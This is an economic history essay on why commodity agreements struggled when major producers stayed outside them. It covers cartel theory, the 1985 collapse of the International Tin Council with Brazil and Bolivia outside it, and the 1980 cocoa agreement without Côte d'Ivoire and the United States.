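
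- finding the combinations of output at which no member can earn more without another earning less
- choosing one of these combinations, which decides how they share the revenue
- detecting members who exceed their quotas
- deterring them from doing so

Osborne proposed that loyal members respond to cheating by raising their shipments in proportion, so that the cheater could not increase its market share. Suppose three exporters have quotas of 45,000, 27,000 and 18,000 tonnes at a price of $1,000 a tonne. If the smallest ships 20,000 tonnes, the price falls to $940 and its revenue rises from $18 million to $18.8 million. If the other two also raise their shipments by a ninth, the total reaches 100,000 tonnes, the price falls to $700 and the cheater earns only $14 million.

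Carrying out this threat can be expensive. In the example, the two loyal exporters would earn $56 million between them by retaliating, compared with $67.7 million if they let the cheating pass. Chambers and Woolverton thought that a loyal member would usually lose less by retaliating. The economist Holahan had objected that retaliation might not pay when producers' costs were extremely unequal, but Chambers and Woolverton agreed with Osborne that this mattered little in practice. His objection is harder to dismiss for tin, where the highest-cost producers in the 1970s spent three times as much per tonne as the lowest-cost ones, according to Rogers.

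Members could try the same threat against an outsider by matching its growth, but they would have to give up the floor price they had agreed to defend. This would also hurt high-cost members first. Mallory describes Brazil's tin mines as the cheapest in the world and almost all of Bolivia's as expensive.

Chambers and Woolverton left out competition from other exporters because the United States, Canada and Australia supplied about 97 percent of the world's net wheat exports between 1971 and 1973. With *e* at 0.3 and *n* at 0.5, a 97 percent share gives an elasticity of only 0.32, so other exporters would have made little difference. But farmers in the importing countries also compete with imported wheat. If a higher price led them to grow more, their countries would import less, and *e* should be larger than consumers' response alone would make it.

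Much of the textbook theory of cartels concentrates on cheating. Ulen (1979), in *A Critique of Cartel Theory*, objected that the theory ignored entry by new firms, rivalry in investment, and the limits of each firm's capacity. Ulen opened the paper with a remark by John Murray Forbes, a nineteenth-century railroad president: "We can stand a good deal of cheating better than competition." Levenstein and Suslow (2006) surveyed research on cartels and similarly concluded that cheating sometimes broke cartels up, but new entrants and the need to adjust to changing conditions were bigger challenges.

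### When a large producer gains by joining

A very large producer has less reason to stay out, because cutting its own output raises the price. d'Aspremont and Gabszewicz (1986), in *On the Stability of Collusion*, give a simple example in which firms have no production costs and a firm that leaves the cartel competes with it as an equal. If an industry has two firms and their joint profit as a cartel would be 100, each earns 50 by cooperating and about 44 by competing, so a firm with half the market stays. With three firms and the same joint profit, each member's share is about 33, but a firm that leaves earns about 44, so a firm with a third of the market leaves.

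Under the earlier elasticities, an outsider that supplies 22 percent of the world's metal earns more by staying out than by joining. If it stays out while members with 52 percent of supply raise the price by 10 percent, its revenue rises from $22 million to $25.4 million. If it joins, it cuts output by 5.8 percent like the other members and earns $22.8 million.

Staying out is more profitable for the large producer only if the others will support the price without it. Doing so would reduce their own revenue, so they might well give up, leaving the outsider with its original $22 million. On these figures, the large producer earns more by joining unless it expects the others to raise the price by more than about 2.4 percent on their own. Joining also saves it the cost of mining the tonnes it gives up.

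A treaty's threshold for entry into force can increase the pressure to join. If the treaty cannot take effect without a certain producer, that producer cannot stay out and still benefit from the supported price. But this pressure works only if the other governments are prepared to abandon the agreement if that producer stays out. In 1981, the cocoa countries instead put their agreement into force without Côte d'Ivoire.

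## Tin: Brazil, China and Bolivia outside the International Tin Council

According to Rogers, members of the first post-war tin agreement mined around 90 percent of the world's tin when it took effect in 1956. Mallory found that the International Tin Council (ITC), which ran the agreements, covered 74 percent of world production by 1980 and only 52 percent by 1984. The 1956 figure may leave out China and the Soviet Union, so the decline before 1980 may have been smaller than it appears.

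The producing members hardly changed in the first 25 years. The fifth agreement, which began in 1976, had the same six producers as the first, plus Australia, previously a consuming member. New producers stayed out, and Bolivia left in 1982. In 1984 Bolivia, China and Brazil, the world's fourth, fifth and sixth largest producers, were all outside the council.

### Why coverage fell to 52 percent

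Most of the fall from 74 to 52 percent probably came from Bolivia's departure and the members' own export cuts, rather than from a surge of new tin from outside the Council.

The sixth treaty's list of producers gives Bolivia 15.6 percent, which overstates its share of world production because the list left out China. Scaling that figure down in the same proportion as the shares of Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand gives about 11.5 percent. The table starts from this lower figure and assumes, for illustration, that the remaining members cut their output by a third while other producers kept theirs unchanged.

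| | Members' output | Outsiders' output | Members' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 74.0 | 26.0 | 74% |
| Bolivia leaves | 62.5 | 37.5 | 62.5% |
| Members cut output by a third | 41.7 | 37.5 | 53% |

*Output as a percentage of world production in 1980.*

The members' actual export cut was larger than this, at almost 40 percent, though their production may have fallen by less because smuggled tin still had to be mined. Cuts on this scale would have brought coverage close to 52 percent even if production outside the council had not grown. Brazil's output did grow, but Bolivia's had been falling since 1977, so total production outside the council grew by less than Brazil's did.

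### Brazil's cheap tin

Brazil's mines produced 6,645 tonnes of tin in 1979 and 44,000 in 1988, by which time Brazil was the world's largest producer. World consumption of tin metal rose only from 185,700 to 189,000 tonnes over the same period, so most of Brazil's extra tin had to replace tin from elsewhere.

ECLAC (1989), a study by the United Nations' economic commission for Latin America and UNCTAD, reports that Brazil had the lowest production costs in the world because most of its tin was alluvial. Alluvial ore lies in loose sand and gravel, so miners can wash it out without digging tunnels. Brazil's gravels were richer than those of Malaysia and Thailand, which had mined their alluvial tin for much longer and had used up much of the best ground. Only Indonesia had comparable costs, though a good part of its output came from expensive gravel pump mines.

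Smelting and refining cost twice as much in Brazil as in Malaysia or Thailand, mainly because the smelters were far from the mines. Brazil still had a cost advantage, since mining makes up most of the cost of producing tin.

The largest Brazilian producer was Paranapanema, which Mallory describes as the world's leading private tin company. In the early 1980s it opened the Pitinga mine in the Amazon rainforest north of Manaus. By 1985, Paranapanema was producing more tin than all of Bolivia.

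Lists of the council's members differ on whether Brazil had once belonged as a consumer. Brazil was not a founding member. In April 1973, during the fourth agreement, the trade minister Sir Geoffrey Howe told the British Parliament that Brazil was not a member (Hansard, 1973). Brazil also does not appear among the parties to the fifth agreement in the UK Parliament's *International Tin Agreement, 1975* (1975), or among the members of the sixth.

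The treaties' annexes may have caused some of the confusion, because a country could appear in an annex without joining. According to the *United Nations Tin Conference* (1975), the annexes to the fifth agreement list the seven producers and 28 consumers that took part in the negotiating conference. The sixth agreement lists Brazil as a producer, although Brazil never joined it. If Brazil was ever a member as a consumer, it must have been in the 1960s or briefly in the mid-1970s, before its output had much effect on the price. During the years when its output did affect the price, Brazil had no quota and no votes on the council as either a producer or a consumer.

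### Bolivia and China

Bolivia left for reasons opposite to Brazil's. Almost all of its tin lay underground, in ore that was complex and expensive to refine, and its costs were among the highest in the world. High-cost producers wanted the council to keep the price range high and, if export quotas were necessary, to give them generous ones. Bolivia decided that the sixth agreement did not serve its interests because it offered too little of either.

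Tin had traditionally brought in about a quarter of Bolivia's export earnings, so a 40 percent cut in tin exports, with no change in price, would have cost the country about a tenth of its total export earnings. Outside the agreement, Bolivia could sell all the tin it produced at a price that other countries were supporting. But it lacked the cheap reserves to take a larger share of the market, and its output kept declining.

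China's role before 1985 is harder to measure. It was the fifth-largest producer in 1984, just ahead of Brazil, and Rogers lists Chinese smelters with a combined capacity of 16,000 to 22,000 tonnes a year. But China was also a large consumer. Rogers notes that Communist countries on the whole used about as much tin as they produced, and occasionally bought or sold fairly small amounts abroad. Tin that stayed in China did not add to the surplus the council was trying to remove. ECLAC names China, after Brazil, as a significant new supplier to the world market around the time of the collapse, but Mallory singles out only Brazil among the outsiders whose exports jumped beforehand.

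In 1982 Britain had serious doubts about an agreement that would not bind Bolivia, Brazil or the United States. But it joined, partly to preserve some influence for consumers and partly to avoid damaging its relations with producing countries, especially Malaysia.

The missing members also left the council short of money. Governments contributed only enough for 20,000 of the 30,000 tonnes planned for the normal buffer stock. The fifth agreement had ended with a stock of 49,385 tonnes, half of which passed to the sixth. The new agreement therefore started with a lot of tin and little cash, just as it needed cash to support the price.

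### Export cuts and a higher floor

In July 1981, an unknown buyer began buying so much tin that the price rose 22 percent in four months, to about £9,000 a tonne. The Department of Industry's *Commodity Arrangements* (1982) reported press speculation that south-east Asian producers were responsible, and suggested that the buyer's main purpose was to justify a higher price range. In 1986, Malaysia's government admitted that it had been the buyer and had lost millions of dollars.

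The council raised its price range in late 1981, during the deepest recession in fifty years. It then had to defend the new floor, and in April 1982 it imposed strict export controls. The buffer stock bought 51,665 tonnes of tin that year, more than a quarter of the world's normal annual consumption.

Brazil can have supplied very little of the 1982 surplus. It exported 14,278 tonnes in 1984, over 50 percent more than in 1983, so its 1983 exports were below about 9,500 tonnes. If its 1982 exports were no higher, the manager would still have had to buy more than 40,000 tonnes even with no Brazilian tin on the market.

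By 1984 outside supply had become a larger part of the problem. World mine output in 1980 was somewhat over 200,000 tonnes, of which the members other than Bolivia produced about 130,000. Cutting their output by almost 40 percent would have withheld roughly 50,000 tonnes a year. By 1984 Brazil was exporting at least 7,600 tonnes more than it had mined in 1979. On these rough figures, Brazil's additional tin and the 14,000 tonnes of smuggled tin replaced about two fifths of what the members withheld, with most of the replacement coming from smuggling.

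This restraint was losing the members sales, and their governments knew that other producers might fill the gap left by any further cut. Canada was also expected to open its first tin mine in 1985.

### Brazil refuses to join

The council's officers had often warned that they could not defend the floor price indefinitely without more money. In May 1985, the executive chairman told members that the market might collapse and leave the council with debts larger than the value of its tin. The council could stop defending the floor, lower it, raise more money or tighten export controls, but tighter controls would work only if countries outside the council took part.

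Malaysia had been pressing Brazil to restrain its exports since at least the spring. In September, it sent a delegation to Brazil to ask it once more to join the council (Mayo and Casteel, 1986, *The changing face of Latin America's tin industry*). Later that month, Malaysia's minister for primary industries, Paul Leong, warned that the international market could collapse if Brazil did not reduce its output. Brazil replied that its industry was too young and had too many investments still to pay off for it to keep to quotas or help finance the buffer stock.

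Brazil's tin exports in 1984 were worth about £132 million at that year's average London price of £9,212 a tonne. If Brazil had joined the International Tin Council and accepted a quota that cut its exports by 40 percent, they would have earned about £79 million at the same price. A quota based on its output in earlier years would have been even smaller.

Brazil also stood to lose if the price collapsed. At £4,000 a tonne, the same exports would have brought in only £57 million, less than Brazil would have earned as a member with the price supported. Refusing to join made sense if Brazil expected others to keep supporting the price, or if it thought the agreement would fail even with its help. It could survive a collapse better than anyone else, because its mines could cover their costs at prices that would close most of its competitors.

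### Why the floor stayed where it was

Canada wanted a lower floor price. Malaysia strongly opposed this and had enough votes to block it alone. At the end of March 1985, the council reached a compromise that left the floor unchanged but let the buffer stock manager trade below it.

A lower floor would also have brought losses that the members did not know about. Britain's trade secretary, Paul Channon, disclosed in the 1986 debate printed in Hansard's *Tin industry* that the manager had agreed to sell 60,000 tonnes of tin at a future date without fixing the price. If the support price fell by £1,000 a tonne, the council would receive £60 million less for that tin. Each further contract of this kind that it used to hold the price up would add to the loss if the price fell.

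Channon told Parliament that Britain had tried to get proper accounts from the manager, but that no other member had supported it and it held only 4 to 5 percent of the votes. The council published its stock figures quarterly, in arrears, and left out tin that dealers were holding on its behalf.

### Currency movements and the halt of 24 October 1985

The council set its price range in Malaysian ringgit, a currency linked to the US dollar, but it borrowed and traded mainly in pounds. As the dollar rose, the same floor price became more expensive to defend in London, increasing from the equivalent of £7,000 a tonne in July 1982 to more than £10,000 in early 1985. The average London price rose from £7,301 in 1982 to £9,481 in the first ten months of 1985, although the dollar price had fallen from its peak in early 1982.

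In April and May 1985 the pound recovered, which would have made purchases cheaper if the council had still had cash. Instead it had large loans secured on tin, whose value in pounds was now falling. If it had borrowed 75 percent of the value of 10,000 tonnes when the price was £10,000 a tonne, the loan would have been £75 million. At £8,330, the price on the day before trading stopped, the same tin would support a loan of only about £62.5 million, and the bank would want more tin or cash to cover the other £12.5 million.

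Banks began to ask for more security and refuse new loans, and metal traders asked for larger deposits on the council's contracts. In September, the manager sought an accord with the outside producers and urged the members to pay for holding the stock until demand recovered. He argued that this would cost less than a collapse would cost the tin industry. The producing countries agreed to plan a contribution of £60 million. In mid-October, one of them promised an early instalment but did not pay it, and the banks then froze the council's credit.

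On the morning of 24 October, the manager telephoned the London Metal Exchange to say he had run out of funds. The exchange suspended trading in tin, and the Kuala Lumpur exchange followed.

A confidential auditors' report put the council's gross liabilities on that day at £897 million. The council owed about a third of this to 16 financial institutions and the rest to metal brokers. It held 52,540 tonnes of tin in its own name, controlled another 26,845 held in the names of banks and brokers, and had contracted to buy 63,504 more. After adjusting for contracts that already had a price, this left 120,819 tonnes to value and probably sell, about eight months of world consumption. Each £1,000 fall in the price per tonne reduced the value of that tin by about £120 million.

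### Paranapanema's offer and the failed rescue

In November, Brazil again refused to help. Paranapanema's shares had lost half their value within two weeks of the halt, so the company had a strong reason to want a rescue even though its government did not want one.

The creditors proposed a new company to take over the council's assets and debts and sell the tin over three years. Governments would contribute £200 million, brokers £50 million and banks £20 million. Most members had given the plan conditional support by early March 1986. Paranapanema then made a late offer to Indonesia and Thailand to contribute cash and freeze its production.

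A freeze would have left Paranapanema producing at its 1985 level, after members had cut their exports sharply for several years. This was still more than the council had obtained from Brazil through its earlier appeals. Indonesia and Thailand rejected the rescue on 6 March. Indonesia objected that its £15 million share was out of proportion to what it would gain. Mallory suggests that both countries mainly disliked a plan that would benefit creditors without restoring the buffer stock's support for the price, though they may also have wanted high-cost producers such as Bolivia to go out of business.

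The next day, the trade minister Alan Clark confirmed to the British Parliament that the talks had broken down (Hansard, 1986). The price soon fell below £4,000 a tonne, less than the average cost of production in every country except Brazil. In 1986, Malaysia closed 30 percent of its mines and lost 5,000 jobs, while Thailand closed 40 percent and lost 8,500. Brazil maintained its output, but Bolivia's fell by more than a third. Bolivia's total export earnings fell by 10 percent, about as much as it might have lost from a 40 percent quota cut inside the agreement.

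English courts held that the member governments were not liable for the council's debts. In December 1989, the governments settled for £182.5 million, about 40 percent of what the creditors claimed.

### How much outsiders explain

In 1986 the House of Commons Trade and Industry Committee investigated the collapse and gave great weight to the fact that the council controlled only about half of world production. It concluded that the council's attempts to match supply to demand through export controls were "bound to fail". The buffer stock would then eventually have needed unlimited money.

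The council's history supports only part of this argument. In 1958, the buffer stock ran out of money and the price fell below the floor even though most of the world's producers were in the agreement. The council survived and resumed its work because it had no bank debt, few trading liabilities and a large amount of tin. By 1985, it had borrowed heavily and made enormous commitments to buy and sell. Low coverage can help explain why the price needed so much support, but not why the floor's failure left debts of £897 million.

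If Brazil and Bolivia had been members and had both cut their exports by 40 percent from 1982 to 1984, they would have withheld roughly 43,000 tonnes in all, a little over a third of the 120,819 tonnes left over in 1985. This estimate assumes that Bolivia would otherwise have exported about 25,000 tonnes a year, and Brazil 9,500 in each of the first two years and 14,278 in the third. These assumptions are generous, because Bolivia's output was falling and Brazil's exports were probably lower in 1982.

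That would have helped substantially and might have kept the council solvent for longer, but it would not have removed the surplus. Chinese restraint might have reduced the surplus further, though only to the extent that China was exporting tin.

Outsiders also made the members less willing to cut further, an effect these tonnages don't capture. Producers opposed tighter controls in 1985 partly because they expected non-members to fill the gap. The prospect of growth in Brazil's output alone was enough to make further cuts look pointless. Because Malaysia also blocked a lower floor price, the council was left to rely on borrowed money.

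Mallory lists ten causes in roughly descending order of importance, three of them fundamental and seven that helped to bring on the crisis. The first is the conflict between steadying the price and raising it. The council settled this conflict in the producers' favour, regularly raising the price range and never lowering it. The second is the council's failings as a cartel, among which Mallory includes its inability to discourage outside production and its failure to stop smuggling. The third is the voting rule that gave each large member a near-veto.

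Mallory ranks currency movements first among the precipitating causes and Malaysia's secret purchases second. Those purchases encouraged mines to keep producing and led the council to adopt a floor price it could not defend. He ranks trading in futures, contracts for later delivery, third, but thinks others exaggerated its role because it made a bad situation much worse without creating it. His remaining causes are inaction by British regulators, American stockpile sales, the creditors' poor judgement and the structure of the London exchange.

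The economists Anderson and Gilbert, whose 1988 article Mallory cites, wrote that the agreement had "degenerated into an arrangement for the defense of a non-competitive price floor". They explain how futures trading first strengthened that defence and then magnified the losses. When the council bought futures, it pushed up the price of tin, which raised the value of the tin it already owned and let it buy more futures. Once the price fell, the process ran in reverse.

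According to Rogers, Anderson and Gilbert also suggested that the floor might have held if the dollar had kept rising against the pound. This is plausible because the council's solvency depended on the sterling value of its tin. But a stronger dollar would not have closed mines or created demand for the surplus, and it would have made each new tonne more expensive to buy in London. Currency movements explain the timing of the collapse better than they explain the surplus that led to it.

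Rogers adds that if the manager had been less resourceful in keeping tin off the market, the agreement would probably have collapsed earlier and with far smaller debts.

Mallory's order seems about right, although it is based on judgement rather than measurement. Conflicting aims explain why the floor was too high and stayed there. Outside supply and smuggling made it more expensive to defend, and because the Council had borrowed to defend it, the Council became insolvent when the defence failed. Prest (1986), in *The Collapse of the International Tin Agreement*, similarly concluded that an agreement needs both a realistic price and control over a high proportion of production.

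### Cause of failure or result of the high price?

High prices may have created the competition, as The Northern Miner's *The tin metal scheme that went wrong* argues. Tin rose from $3,700 a ton in 1972 to $16,700 in 1981–82, which stimulated production in countries that could sell as much as they liked. On this view, Brazil's tin production grew because of the council's policy, and a lower floor price would have prevented much of that growth.

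For much of the 1970s, the council struggled to keep the price below its ceiling, so the market largely set the prices that first drew money into new mines. The council kept the price high by buying tin and restricting exports on a large scale only after 1981. That support probably sped up Brazil's expansion and helped its companies pay for mines they had already begun.

Brazil's behaviour after the collapse also suggests that it would have grown anyway. It maintained its output in 1986, when the price had more than halved, and then expanded to 44,000 tonnes by 1988. Some of this would have come from mines that companies had built when prices were high, which could run profitably at lower prices because they were already paid for. But Brazil's costs were low enough to justify a good deal of production without a supported price. *The tin industry since the collapse of the International Tin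 Agreement* (Thoburn, 1994) describes Brazil emerging as a dominant low-cost producer while the old tin exporters of south-east Asia struggled to survive.

The price floor had a clearer effect on high-cost mines and on smuggling. It kept open mines that closed as soon as the support ended, and the high price combined with a tight quota gave miners in member countries a reason to sell illegally. Lowering the floor earlier would have closed some of those mines and made smuggling less profitable, so the buffer stock would have had less tin to buy even if Brazil's output had kept growing.

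## Cocoa: Côte d'Ivoire and the United States refuse the 1980 agreement

The 1980 cocoa agreement had a buffer stock but no export quotas, so a producer outside it did not benefit from members' export limits the way Brazil had in tin. The United States stayed out because it thought the floor price was too high, and Côte d'Ivoire because it thought the floor was too easy to lower.

### The bargain of November 1980

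Governments had made two earlier cocoa agreements, in 1972 and 1975. *ICA 1975* (2019), the International Cocoa Organization's copy of the second treaty, lists annual export quotas and a buffer stock. Neither agreement had much effect. The French government explained in the bill printed by the Sénat that the price ranges had been too low. Cocoa averaged $1.72 a pound in 1977, so the council had no low price to correct.

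By 1980 the average had fallen to $1.13. Governments needed four conferences to agree on a third treaty, mainly because they disagreed about the price, and they concluded it in Geneva on 19 November. The United Nations text gives these terms:

- The buffer stock manager had to buy cocoa when the price was at or below 110 US cents a pound, and sell when it was at or above 150.
- The stock could hold up to 250,000 tonnes, about 15 percent of a year's world crop.
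- A levy of one cent a pound on traded cocoa paid for it.
- The automatic 4-cent cut in both prices, due once the manager had bought more than 100,000 tonnes within 12 months, would lower the buying price to 106. Another 75,000 tonnes within 12 months would lower it to 102.

The rule also raised both prices by 4 cents after large sales. In the first three years, it allowed no more than two changes in a row in the same direction.

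At 110 cents a pound, a tonne of cocoa cost $2,425, and filling the stock would have cost about $606 million. The new agreement inherited a fund built up by the levy under the earlier agreements. The fund held $220.5 million at the end of July 1981, according to the US Department of Agriculture circular *Record World Cocoa Bean Crop Forecast for 1981/82* (1981). By the time buying started, the manager had about $236 million, less than two fifths of what he needed to fill the stock.

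### Opposite objections

The United States had negotiated actively and won several points in the final text, but it still considered 110 cents too high and the automatic cut too weak.

Prices in 1981 supported the American view. The highest monthly average in New York that year was 100.6 cents, in September, so even after both cuts the floor, at 102 cents, would have been above the market. The manager had to buy more than 175,000 tonnes before the second cut took effect. At about $2,400 a tonne, this would have cost about $420 million, so without a loan he would run out of money before that cut.

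Côte d'Ivoire rejected in principle any automatic rule that could lower the floor price, but the other large producers accepted the rule. According to the French bill, the reasoning behind the rule was that cocoa was now in structural surplus and was not a necessity, and that manufacturers could replace it or mix it with other ingredients. Producers might therefore have to accept a lower price to revive consumption.

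Côte d'Ivoire could not avoid a cut by staying out of the agreement, because its cocoa sold on the same world market as everyone else's. It could not have stopped one as a member either, because importers could block the special vote needed to do so. Its refusal makes more sense as a protest, or as pressure for better terms next time, than as an attempt to escape the rule.

A lower floor with no automatic cut would have met one objection from each country, but it might still not have brought both in. Côte d'Ivoire had relatively high production costs and would probably have rejected a much lower floor. The United States wanted a price that would fall quickly if the council had set it too high. Harsher cuts might have satisfied the Americans but would have made the treaty even less acceptable to Côte d'Ivoire.

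### Côte d'Ivoire's reasons at home

Cocoa brought in roughly a fifth to a quarter of Côte d'Ivoire's foreign exchange. The government fixed the price farmers received, which had been 300 CFA francs a kilogram since the 1979/80 season, and kept it there as the world price fell.

In 1981, a kilogram of cocoa was worth roughly 540 CFA francs at the year's average market price and exchange rate (about 272 francs to the dollar). The farmer received 300 francs, which left about 240 for transport, marketing and government revenue. A fall of 4 cents a pound reduced this margin by about 24 francs, or a tenth. The government could pass the loss on to farmers only by lowering the price it had maintained.

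Côte d'Ivoire was also about to harvest much more cocoa. Its planted area had nearly doubled, from 586,300 hectares in 1971/72 to 1,163,000 in 1980/81, but only 721,000 hectares were in production. The figures show an increase of 203,000 hectares in the last year alone. The government's programme was for only 25,000 hectares a year, so part of that increase may be a correction to older figures. Even so, many trees had yet to bear their first crop, and each cent on the price would matter more as they began to produce.

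Côte d'Ivoire had already tried to support the price by holding back its own cocoa in 1979–80. USDA's trade figures are consistent with this. Ivorian cocoa bean exports fell from 244,011 tonnes in 1978 to 170,843 in 1979, although the crop had grown. USDA's *Bumper World Cocoa Bean Crop Harvested in 1981/82* (1982) gives a record 305,284 tonnes for 1980, replacing a much lower preliminary figure.

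Côte d'Ivoire's cocoa exports fell by 73,000 tonnes in 1979. If it held back that amount and sold it in 1980, it received about $50 million less at average prices than it would have in 1979, before storage costs. After this experience it had good reason to want other countries to share the cost of supporting the price. But it also had reason to fear a price floor that would fall during a surplus, when it would be most useful.

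### The manager spends the fund

Cocoa fell to a five-year low in June 1981, averaging about 70 cents a pound. After governments decided to put the agreement into effect without Côte d'Ivoire and the United States, the two largest countries outside it, the price recovered to 88 cents in July, 96 in August and 101 in September, before the buffer stock manager had bought any cocoa.

He started on 28 September and bought almost as fast as the rules allowed. The limits were 10,000 tonnes a day and 35,000 tonnes in any five working days.

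| Date | Total bought (tonnes) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 1981 | 61,325 | – |
| 5 November 1981 | 64,345 | $153 million |
| 15 January 1982 | 77,405 | $183 million |
| End of January 1982 | 87,942 | – |
| 8 March 1982 (planned) | 100,345 | – |

After eight working days, traders could see that the fund would not last. The manager made only token purchases from mid-October and withdrew from the market in early November, when he had enough money left to buy about 36,000 tonnes. The price averaged about 95 cents a pound in October and 88 cents in November. He had paid an average of about 108 cents, well above the futures price, perhaps because physical cocoa sold at a premium or because his average included transport and other costs.

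In November the council's executive committee authorised a search for a commercial loan of up to $120 million. A group of private Brazilian banks offered $85 million, and by late January the members were considering a $75 million loan from them. The members also agreed to double the levy to two cents a pound, but only from October 1982.

The Cocoa Producers' Alliance, a separate group of exporting countries, offered the manager 35,000 tonnes: 15,000 from Brazil, 8,000 from Nigeria, 6,400 from Ghana and 5,600 from Cameroon. Côte d'Ivoire belonged to the alliance but supplied none of this cocoa. At the end of January, the council told the manager to complete the purchase by 8 March. This would take his total past 100,000 tonnes and trigger the first automatic price cut. USDA expected the purchase to exhaust his reserves, leaving him no money to defend the lower price.

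Some producers had come to depend on the buffer stock's purchases. Nigeria paid its farmers well above the world price and was reluctant to sell abroad, hoping that the stock would buy its crop. The stock gave such governments another buyer as well as supporting the market.

The fund ran out in 1982. *Collapsing Cartells* (Martin, 1986) reported that the council still held 100,000 tonnes in April 1986 and that the market price had at times been as much as 30 percent below the floor. The treaty barred the manager from selling this cocoa, except to replace old beans, until the price rose to the selling level, 150 cents before any cuts.

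### How much money the absences cost

Although Côte d'Ivoire stayed outside the agreement, some of its cocoa was still subject to the levy of one cent a pound. Members had to collect the levy themselves on cocoa they imported from non-members, so sales of Ivorian beans to West Germany or the Netherlands still raised money for the fund. The levy was not collected only when one non-member sold to another.

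The largest such flow, from Côte d'Ivoire to the United States, came to 107,136 tonnes of beans in 1981, or 43 percent of American bean imports. A levy on these beans would have raised about $2.4 million over a full year, and Ivorian cocoa butter and unsweetened chocolate would have added nearly $0.3 million. At the prices the manager was paying, this was enough for about 1,100 tonnes of cocoa, which is what he was buying every hour or two in early October.

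These shipments had roughly doubled since 1980, though probably not to avoid the levy. The agreement began only in August 1981, and American bean imports from all countries were already 81 percent higher in the first eight months of that year. USDA attributed the increase to lower prices and to beans becoming cheaper relative to processed cocoa.

Even if every tonne of the 1980/81 Ivorian crop had escaped the levy, the fund would have lost only about $9 million a year of the roughly $37 million that a levy on the whole world crop would have raised. Once the manager had bought 100,000 tonnes, buying the remaining 150,000 at the floor price would have cost about $364 million, or about ten years of income from that worldwide levy.

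In the World Bank's *From cartels to cooperation in agriculture and metals markets*, Baffes and Streifel nevertheless write that the cocoa agreement struggled financially and institutionally because some major producers and consumers were not members. A USDA circular from March 1982 reported a widespread view that the agreement was failing because the price floor was too high and the reserves too small, and treated the absence of Côte d'Ivoire and the United States as a further problem. The levy figures fit the USDA's account better.

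The price movements also point to a shortage of money. Traders knew in July that both countries would be absent, yet the price rose by 45 percent between June and September. It fell back after the manager spent more than half the fund in eight days. Other news may also have affected the price, but traders already knew about the absences by October.

The absence of the United States could have affected the council's finances beyond the levy. The treaty allowed the council to recommend further financing to its members, and the United States was much better able to provide it than the exporters were. But even as a member, it would not have been obliged to contribute, and individual members were not responsible for repaying the council's loans.

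Côte d'Ivoire could have stored cocoa at its own expense. The producers' alliance was considering a stockpile of 60,000 tonnes from the 1982/83 crop, and Côte d'Ivoire, with a quarter of world output, could have contributed more than anyone else. Storing cocoa would have helped far more than its levies. But it could have done this through the alliance without joining the agreement, and joining would not have obliged it to store anything.

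### The surplus, the recession and the dollar

World cocoa stocks had grown for four years before the manager began to buy. USDA compared the crop with grindings, which are the quantity of beans that processors turn into cocoa products and the usual measure of consumption.

| Season | World crop | Grindings | Change in stocks | Ivorian crop | Ivorian share of world crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
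| 1977/78 | 1,511 | 1,409 | +87 | 304 | 20% |
| 1978/79 | 1,501 | 1,464 | +22 | 312 | 21% |
| 1979/80 | 1,652 | 1,493 | +142 | 379 | 23% |
| 1980/81 | 1,689 | 1,580 | +92 | 412 | 24% |
| 1981/82 (forecast) | 1,720 | 1,620 | +79 | 440 | 26% |

*Thousands of tonnes. The change in stocks allows for a 1 percent loss of weight after harvest.*

Stocks grew by 343,000 tonnes in the first four of these seasons, more than the buffer stock could hold. Much of this replaced stocks used up in the shortages of the mid-1970s, when prices soared. But by 1981 traders had plenty of cocoa and expected more.

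Côte d'Ivoire accounts for much of the increase in supply. If its crop had stayed at the 1977/78 level, the world would have produced about 329,000 tonnes less over the next four seasons, almost exactly the amount by which stocks rose or were due to rise. Some of the growth was cocoa from Ghana, which farmers and traders were moving across the border on a large scale because buyers in Côte d'Ivoire paid more. As with smuggled tin, this moved output from a member's figures to a non-member's without adding to world supply.

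Joining the agreement would not have prevented this growth. Most of the Ivorian trees that began bearing in the early 1980s were planted before the treaty took effect. The treaty set no limits on exports and let each exporter decide whether to have a programme for adjusting production. Brazil, which joined, increased its crop from 283,000 tonnes in 1977/78 to 357,000 in 1980/81.

Côte d'Ivoire stayed outside the agreement but still began to slow its expansion. After prices fell, the government ended its subsidies for new planting, fertiliser and sprays, and lowered its planting target from 25,000 hectares a year to 10,000. These decisions could have little effect on trees already planted, and USDA still expected the crop to reach about 500,000 tonnes by the middle of the decade.

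Grindings rose in every season in the table despite the recession, and in the United States they grew by a third in 1981 as cocoa became cheaper. USDA thought they would have grown faster without the poor state of the world economy and the spread of cocoa substitutes. *Analysis of the world cocoa market*, a World Bank study by Akiyama and Duncan, points to a longer-lasting weakness: most cocoa was eaten in rich countries where population and income were growing slowly and demand responded little to price.

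As with tin, a stronger dollar raised the floor in other currencies. The CFA franc, which was pegged to the French franc, fell from an average of about 211 to the dollar in 1980 to 272 in 1981. The floor of 110 cents a pound therefore rose from about 510 CFA francs a kilogram to 660, an increase of 29 percent, without a council vote. Over the same year the market price fell by a fifth in dollars but rose slightly in CFA francs, from about 525 to 540. Cocoa had therefore not become cheaper for French chocolate makers and Ivorian exporters, and the manager was trying to raise its price considerably.

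These figures don't show how much each cause lowered the price. But the surplus, the recession and the dollar would all have affected the market even if Côte d'Ivoire and the United States had joined, and the extra levies would have bought hardly any more cocoa.

The purchases may still have helped producers. According to the trade and development bulletin SUNS (1987), the cocoa organisation's head, Erbynn, told an UNCTAD meeting in 1987 that the purchases had earned producing countries an extra $1.0 to $1.2 billion between 1981/82 and 1983/84, at a cost of about $170 million. With output of roughly 1.6 million tonnes a year, that would mean they raised the price by about 10 cents a pound for three years.

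Erbynn had an interest in a favourable estimate, and his cost figure looks low, since the manager had spent $183 million by mid-January 1982. But if demand responds little to price, storing even 6 percent of a year's crop can raise the price noticeably. If he was right, Côte d'Ivoire received about a quarter of the gain, some $250 to $300 million, without joining the agreement.

### Côte d'Ivoire joins in 1986

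Negotiations to replace the 1980 agreement took nearly two years and five rounds. In March 1986, Côte d'Ivoire's agriculture minister again refused to join, according to Sri Lanka's *Economic Review* (1986). He argued that anonymous speculators in New York, Chicago, London and Paris set cocoa prices, and that the proposed agreement could not guarantee producers a fair price as their costs rose.

Other governments persuaded the minister to return, and producers and consumers then agreed on the price levels and how to adjust them. He endorsed the result as a "dynamic compromise" and said the new agreement had more money and was much better able to steady prices. The stock's basic capacity remained 250,000 tonnes, with the possibility of another 100,000.

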